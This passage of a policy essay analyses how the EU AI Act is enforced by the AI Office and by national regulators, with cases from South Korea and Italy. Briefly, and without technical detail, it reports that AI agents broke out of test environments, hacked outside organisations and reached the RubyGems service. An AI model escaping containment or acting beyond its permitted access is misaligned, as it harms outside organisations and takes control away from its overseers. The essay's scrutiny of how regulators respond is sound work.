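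The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, under the title "Simple request for information". *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Most of the questions seem to have been about copyright and training data. The Office also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release.

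Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told Euractiv that the Commission had not sent the security request to every provider because it had been in close dialogue with some. On copyright, the Commission had written to companies that had not published their training-data summary or had not answered informal questions. In May, Christoph had suggested sending requests to every signatory of the code as a routine check. The Office instead used its formal power mainly where informal contact had failed or hardly begun, an approach similar to the pyramid's.

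The Commission's tone hardened in September. Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and hacked into outside organisations. Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was time for providers to "get their house in order" and that, in extreme cases, the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The German writer Patrick Cornelißen (2026) relays these remarks from the news agency AFP in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to mention recall publicly in connection with specific incidents, but thinks a recall is unlikely. If Cornelißen is right, Regnier's mention of recall was close to the bluffing of Hawkins's officers, though the law does provide for a severe penalty.

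In October, the Office sent formal requests to the two companies themselves after finding the documents they had voluntarily handed over about the incidents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Office had again tried cooperation first, then escalated by one step.

### Reasons for persuasion and for early firmness

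Several features of the industry favour persuasion. The Office deals with a few large providers that can expect to meet it again for years, and tit-for-tat works best under these conditions. Those providers also know much more about their models than any official does, and cooperation can give regulators some of that knowledge. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Because the technology changes fast, officials may also find it easier to renegotiate a commitment than to keep rewriting detailed orders.

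The severity of the possible harm and the difficulty of detecting breaches both favour deterrence. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Researchers published an account of the attack in September, and the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report the Act required. The Office may never learn of other accidents, because it depends on companies to report their own.

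The Office has opened several channels for outsiders to give it information. People who work with a provider can report violations anonymously through a whistleblower tool, which could bring in tips like those nursing-home staff gave Braithwaite's inspectors. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider, but the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires them to identify themselves. Some will hesitate to do so because they depend on the provider. If their complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear their views before it closes the case. This gives outsiders a small role in enforcement, far smaller than the one public interest groups would have under Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism.

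Staffing is a problem for both styles of enforcement. In July the Office had 145 employees, with 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The August requests alone went to about as many companies as the compliance team has members. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

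Court cases and patient bargaining both take a lot of staff time. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the July letter, wants the Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. She expects the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". Christoph makes a similar point about the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's duties taking effect for the largest platforms. It imposed no fines in the first year, but Christoph believes that platforms began to take the law more seriously. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits the evidence from the paper mills.

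The Office could reasonably be patient about how providers reduce risks, because the right method is often uncertain. It could be strict about late incident reports and misleading answers to its questions, because it relies on the information in them for nearly everything else it does. A false answer should also be easier to prove than an inadequate risk assessment.

### Incidents during internal testing

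The case against OpenAI and Anthropic is harder to make because the incidents happened while the companies were testing their models. However, the Commission says that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Virkkunen has also said the existing rules are adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

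Some lawyers disagree, because the Act exempts research activities. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around ideas such as placing a product on the market. In his view, applying the Office's powers to unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions". Restriction, withdrawal and recall are especially ill-suited to such models, since all three concern a model's availability to customers.

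The Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose better, because a risk assessment that begins at release comes too late for a model that escapes before then. But the exemption gives the companies a serious argument, and only the courts can settle the dispute. Pandit suggests checking instead whether companies have kept their promises under the code of practice. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it, committing to reassess risks after serious incidents and to report cyber incidents.

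Until a court decides whether the Act covers internal testing, a request for information carries little risk for the Commission, but a fine carries much more. If the Court of Justice cancelled a fine because the Act does not cover internal testing, every provider would learn that the Office has no power over such testing.

The Commission may soon take that risk. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that it was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment even though they happened during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

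## How national authorities can enforce the AI Act

The AI Office deals with a few dozen model providers. National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale comply with EU law, are responsible for most of the other companies that sell or use AI systems. These companies range from makers of medical devices to estate agents, and few have dealt with an AI regulator before.

### What they enforce now and what comes later

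Since 2 August 2026, national authorities have enforced two sets of rules. The first bans practices such as manipulating people, exploiting their vulnerabilities or scoring them unfairly. The second requires chatbots to tell users that they are not human, companies to label deepfakes, and AI-generated content to carry marks that software can read. From 2 December 2026, a further ban applies to systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

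The Act's most demanding rules, for "high-risk" systems, do not apply yet. Some of these systems are used in sensitive areas such as biometric identification, critical infrastructure and the courts, while others are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the rules for the sensitive areas from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028.

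According to the regulation's preamble, the delay is due partly to late technical standards and partly to the late establishment of national authorities. The delay gives firms time to prepare, but it doesn't help those that had already spent money preparing, and it may encourage others to wait for another postponement. Firms also have a reason to release high-risk systems early, because systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

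The same regulation made the AI Office solely responsible for two kinds of AI system. The first is a system, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one made by another company in the same group. The second is AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, such as TikTok or Google Search. National authorities remain responsible for some systems of the first kind, including those for critical infrastructure and the courts.

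National authorities also remain responsible for most businesses that use the systems the AI Office supervises. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, an advertiser on a large platform stays under its national regulator even though the Office supervises the platform's own AI. If a national authority suspects that a company supervised by the Office has broken the rules, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

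### From advice to fines

National powers also form a pyramid, with advice at the base. The amending regulation allows authorities to guide firms, especially small ones, on how to apply the Act. Many companies seem willing to cooperate. According to the European Commission, more than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code on marking and labelling AI-generated content by early August.

Each country must also have at least one regulatory sandbox by August 2027, alone or jointly with others. In a sandbox, a firm tests a new system under official supervision before release, following a plan agreed with the authority. Under Article 57, the authority cannot fine participants for breaching the Act if they keep to the plan and follow its guidance in good faith. These firms can therefore show officials a problem without risking such a fine. But sandboxes attract firms that want help, so they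 will do little to make other firms comply.

Authorities can next issue warnings, where national law provides for them. If an authority has good reason to think that a system threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must follow the procedure in *Article 79* of the AI Act. It first evaluates the system, and can obtain documents, data sets and source code to do so. If it finds a breach, it must order the company to correct the system, withdraw it from the market or recall it within 15 working days at most.

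If a company does not do enough in that time, the authority bans, restricts, withdraws or recalls the system in that country. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's bans. If nobody objects, the other authorities must also take suitable measures in their own markets.

The officers Hawkins studied could negotiate with a polluter for months over how quickly it would clean up. Under Article 79, an authority has little room to negotiate once it has found a breach, so most bargaining has to happen earlier, while officials are deciding whether to open an evaluation.

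The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*, an online copy of the Act's penalty rules, sets out three levels of fine. The maximum at each level is a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large firms and whichever is lower for small ones. The last column of the table shows the maximum for a small firm with a turnover of €2 million.

| Breach | Maximum for a large firm | Maximum for the small firm |
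|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | €140,000 |
| Most other duties, including transparency | €15 million or 3% | €60,000 |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | €20,000 |

Companies that have just outgrown the small-firm category also get the lower maximum, except for prohibited practices.

If the small firm thinks it has a 10% chance of being fined for unlabelled content, its expected fine is at most €6,000. If proper labelling costs more than that, a firm that cares only about profit will take the risk. A company that sells only one product would lose far more if it had to withdraw it. Withdrawal is therefore probably a stronger threat to small firms than a fine, but authorities can order it only when the product is dangerous enough to justify it.

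### Firms that cannot comply and firms that will not

Unlike the AI Office, a national authority may contact a particular company only once, so it has little chance to use tit-for-tat. Many breaches will probably come from ignorance. For example, an estate agent who uses AI to improve a video of a flat may not know that the law can require a label. A letter would teach the agent the rule, as a fine would, and would cost everyone less.

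Other firms know the rule but lack the staff or skill to follow it. Fining them takes away money they need to fix the problem, so advice, a regulatory sandbox or a simpler form helps more. The Commission is to produce a simplified documentation form for smaller makers of high-risk systems.

By contrast, the seller of an app that "undresses" people in photographs understands the new ban and profits from breaking it. A friendly warning would only give the seller more time to profit, so an authority should start near the top of the enforcement pyramid.

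The ban reflects a similar difference, since it covers both systems designed to make such images and ordinary image generators that foreseeably make them because the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The provider of an ordinary generator may only need to learn which precautions are adequate.

Officials often cannot tell from a breach whether a firm did not know the rule or chose to ignore it. A letter that explains the rule and sets a short deadline helps, because a firm that did not know the rule will usually correct the problem, while one that ignores the letter gives officials a reason to get tougher within the same case. Article 99 supports this approach by listing cooperation, intent and whether the firm reported its own breach among the factors that affect a fine. Intent or negligence is only one factor under Article 99, whereas the Commission must prove one or the other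 before it can fine a model provider.

A letter from a regulator is unlikely to deter firms that do not expect to receive one. Paper mills reacted to fines on their neighbours, but small businesses in different trades are less likely to hear about each other's penalties. The amending regulation requires the AI Office to publish its penalty decisions on AI systems and name the companies. National authorities would gain at least as much as the AI Office from publicising their penalties.

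Breaches of some duties will be easier to detect than others. Officials can check remotely whether images carry a machine-readable mark. An undisclosed chatbot is harder to find, because people who mistake it for a human won't know to complain.

### South Korea's grace period

A government can also choose the compliance style for a whole country. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the science ministry promised that for at least a year it would generally not investigate or fine companies, according to the US International Trade Administration. The exceptions are cases that involve deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026) reports that a support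 desk helps businesses prepare.

Critics think the policy removes the law's force. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar no bite*, from an association of privacy professionals, quotes ministry documents describing the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". Even after the grace period, the penalties will be modest. Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* puts the maximum fine for failing to label AI-generated content at 30 million won, about $20,400.

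Korea's policy goes further than the compliance style that Hawkins observed. The officers he studied could always hint at prosecution, whereas Korean officials have announced in advance that they will punish almost nobody. This suits firms that need time to learn, but it also lets unwilling firms ignore the law for a year with little risk of punishment. Korea kept the duties in force, so officials can still advise a company about an actual breach. The EU postponed the high-risk duties themselves, so national authorities will have no breaches of them to correct until December 2027.

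### How ready the member states are

Several EU countries have had no authority in place to enforce the rules that already apply to companies. Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. In March 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list included only eight of the 27 national contact points. An April copy of the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* also shows eight, three of which still awaited final national approval.

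By 17 June, nine countries had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify products, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act. Another twelve had made partial progress, such as a draft law. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had designated neither.

The two counts measure different things. Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta were among the institute's nine but missing from the Commission's April list. The number has probably risen since June. Poland's lower house had just passed its law, and in July Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, had a web page about the German contact point, *Single Point of Contact*.

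Designating authorities may not be enough to give people a way to complain. In August, the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) that Denmark still had no route for complaints. It also reported that the country had not named a supervisor, which is hard to reconcile with a Danish law that had designated three authorities a year earlier.

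If a country has no enforcement authority, the chance of a penalty is close to zero, however large the fines in Article 99. Having an authority but no penalty rules is only slightly better. The Act sets the maximum fines, but each country must write its own rules for imposing them, and until it does, officials who threaten a fine are bluffing. Reiss, drawing on Hawkins's book, warned that officers with weak powers are tempted to exaggerate their threats, and that warning applies directly here.

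Other countries can only partly make up for a member state that has no enforcement authority. If Italy bans a dangerous system and nobody objects, the other member states must act as well, but a state without an authority has nobody to take the product off its market. The Commission can start legal proceedings against governments that miss the deadline for appointing one, and the credibility of the threat of escalation depends on how willing the Commission is to do so.

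### Finland and Italy

Finland and Italy, two of the nine countries, have organised enforcement differently. Finland's law, in force since January 2026, gives the work to several existing regulators, including the Energy Authority, the Medicines Agency and Traficom, the transport and communications agency. Traficom is also the contact point. Italy's law, in force since October 2025, names the National Cybersecurity Agency as both market surveillance authority and contact point.

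The Finnish arrangement should make tit-for-tat easier, because a medicines regulator already knows many of the companies whose AI it will inspect and will meet them again over other matters. But dividing enforcement among several regulators risks inconsistency, or confusion about whose warning counts, as Baldwin and Black found with illegal waste dumping in Britain. Italy's single agency avoids this risk but will know less about most of the firms it contacts.

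The two countries differ less in their sanctions than in their institutions, because the AI Act lets authorities in both order the same corrective measures, up to recall (Article 79), and sets the same maximum fines (Article 99). Each government decides which warnings and other non-monetary measures to add, and whether a regulator or a court imposes the fines.

### The Italian case against ChatGPT

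Italy also has the best-known example of a national regulator escalating against an AI company. The data protection authority, known as the Garante, rather than the cybersecurity agency, brought the case under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The case therefore does not show how courts will read the AI Act, but it shows what can happen to a penalty after a regulator announces it.

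On 20 March 2023, a data breach exposed information about ChatGPT users. Within days the Garante opened an investigation and restricted the service, which made Italy the first Western country to ban ChatGPT. The Garante lifted the restriction a short time later, after OpenAI made changes. The regulator had started near the top of the enforcement pyramid and moved down when the company cooperated.

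The investigation continued, and in November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. According to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Garante accused the company of failing to report the breach, training its models without first identifying a legal basis, telling users too little and not checking their ages. It also alleged that OpenAI had never run an information campaign required by an earlier order. In the new decision, the Garante ordered a six-month campaign across Italian media, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025).

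The Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. Rijo reports in *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds* that the Garante lost jurisdiction when OpenAI established an Irish subsidiary in 2024. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. The law firm still considers the result as bad for the Garante in practice as a defeat on the merits.

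The quick restriction therefore achieved more than the fine, which came 19 months after the investigation began and was later overturned. The restriction cut OpenAI off from its Italian users until it made changes. By the time the Garante was ready to punish the company, OpenAI had reorganised and Italy no longer had jurisdiction over the case.

Under the AI Act, a similar complaint about ChatGPT would go to the AI Office from the start. But a national authority could still lose jurisdiction partway through a case. For example, if it were investigating a start-up whose product runs on another company's model, and that company bought the start-up, the new owner could argue that only the AI Office may act because the product and the model now come from the same group. The authority could pass its evidence to the Office, but it might wait four months to learn whether the Office would take the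 case.
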